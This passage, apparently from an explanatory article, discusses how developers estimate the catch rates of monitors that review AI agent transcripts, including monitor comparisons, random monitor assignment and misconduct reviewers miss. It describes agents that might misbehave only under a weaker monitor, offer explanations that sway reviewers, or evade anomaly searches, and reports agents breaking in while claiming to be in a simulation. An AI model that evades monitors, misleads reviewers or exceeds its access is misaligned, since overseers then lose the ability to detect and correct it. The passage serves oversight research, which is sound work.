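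OpenAI could use comparisons between its monitors to put an upper limit on the weaker ones' catch rates. It found that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those running on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Diario TI reports that OpenAI attributes part of this lead to a prompt tuned for Sol and that OpenAI published no detection rates. If the Luna monitor found 60 cases for every 80 that the Sol monitor found, Luna's catch rate could be at most 75%, but the comparison would not limit Sol's rate.

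The method also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on which monitor reads its transcript. An agent that could tell might misbehave only under the weaker monitor, and *v* would then depend on *z*. Assigning monitors at random after each run finishes prevents this, as long as the agent can't predict the assignment.

### Misconduct that no reviewer recognises

None of these methods can count misconduct that nobody recognises. Nobody replays an incident they haven't identified, and a reviewer may read a harmful transcript in a random sample and approve it. Even if two detectors flag such a transcript, people will dismiss it as a false alarm.

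The estimates therefore apply only to misconduct that reviewers can recognise. The catch rate in the 5% sample example was 71%. If reviewers would fail to recognise 30% of all misconduct even when they read it, the monitor flags and a reviewer confirms 71% of the remaining 70%, or about 50% of all misconduct. The developer can't tell from its own records that the unrecognised 30% exists.

Anthropic's first account of its incidents shows how a careful reviewer can go wrong. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internals, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased and their behaviour misaligned. The break-ins were never in doubt, so they would have counted as harmful either way.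 If the action had been subtler, the reviewer's decision to label it harmful might have depended on whether they believed the agent's explanation.

Some misconduct is discovered only later, through its effects or a better search. The January incident was found in August, so a catch rate calculated in February would have left it out. Developers should keep unflagged transcripts and recalculate old estimates when they find new cases.

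Other searches don't require a reviewer to know in advance what misconduct looks like. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of agent runs to find unusual patterns, and exposed a previously unknown flaw in a benchmark this way. OpenAI has models look for signs in users' reactions that an answer failed to help them, which can reveal problems the users haven't noticed. Neither method would detect misconduct by an agent that behaves the same way in every group of runs and whose users are content with the results.
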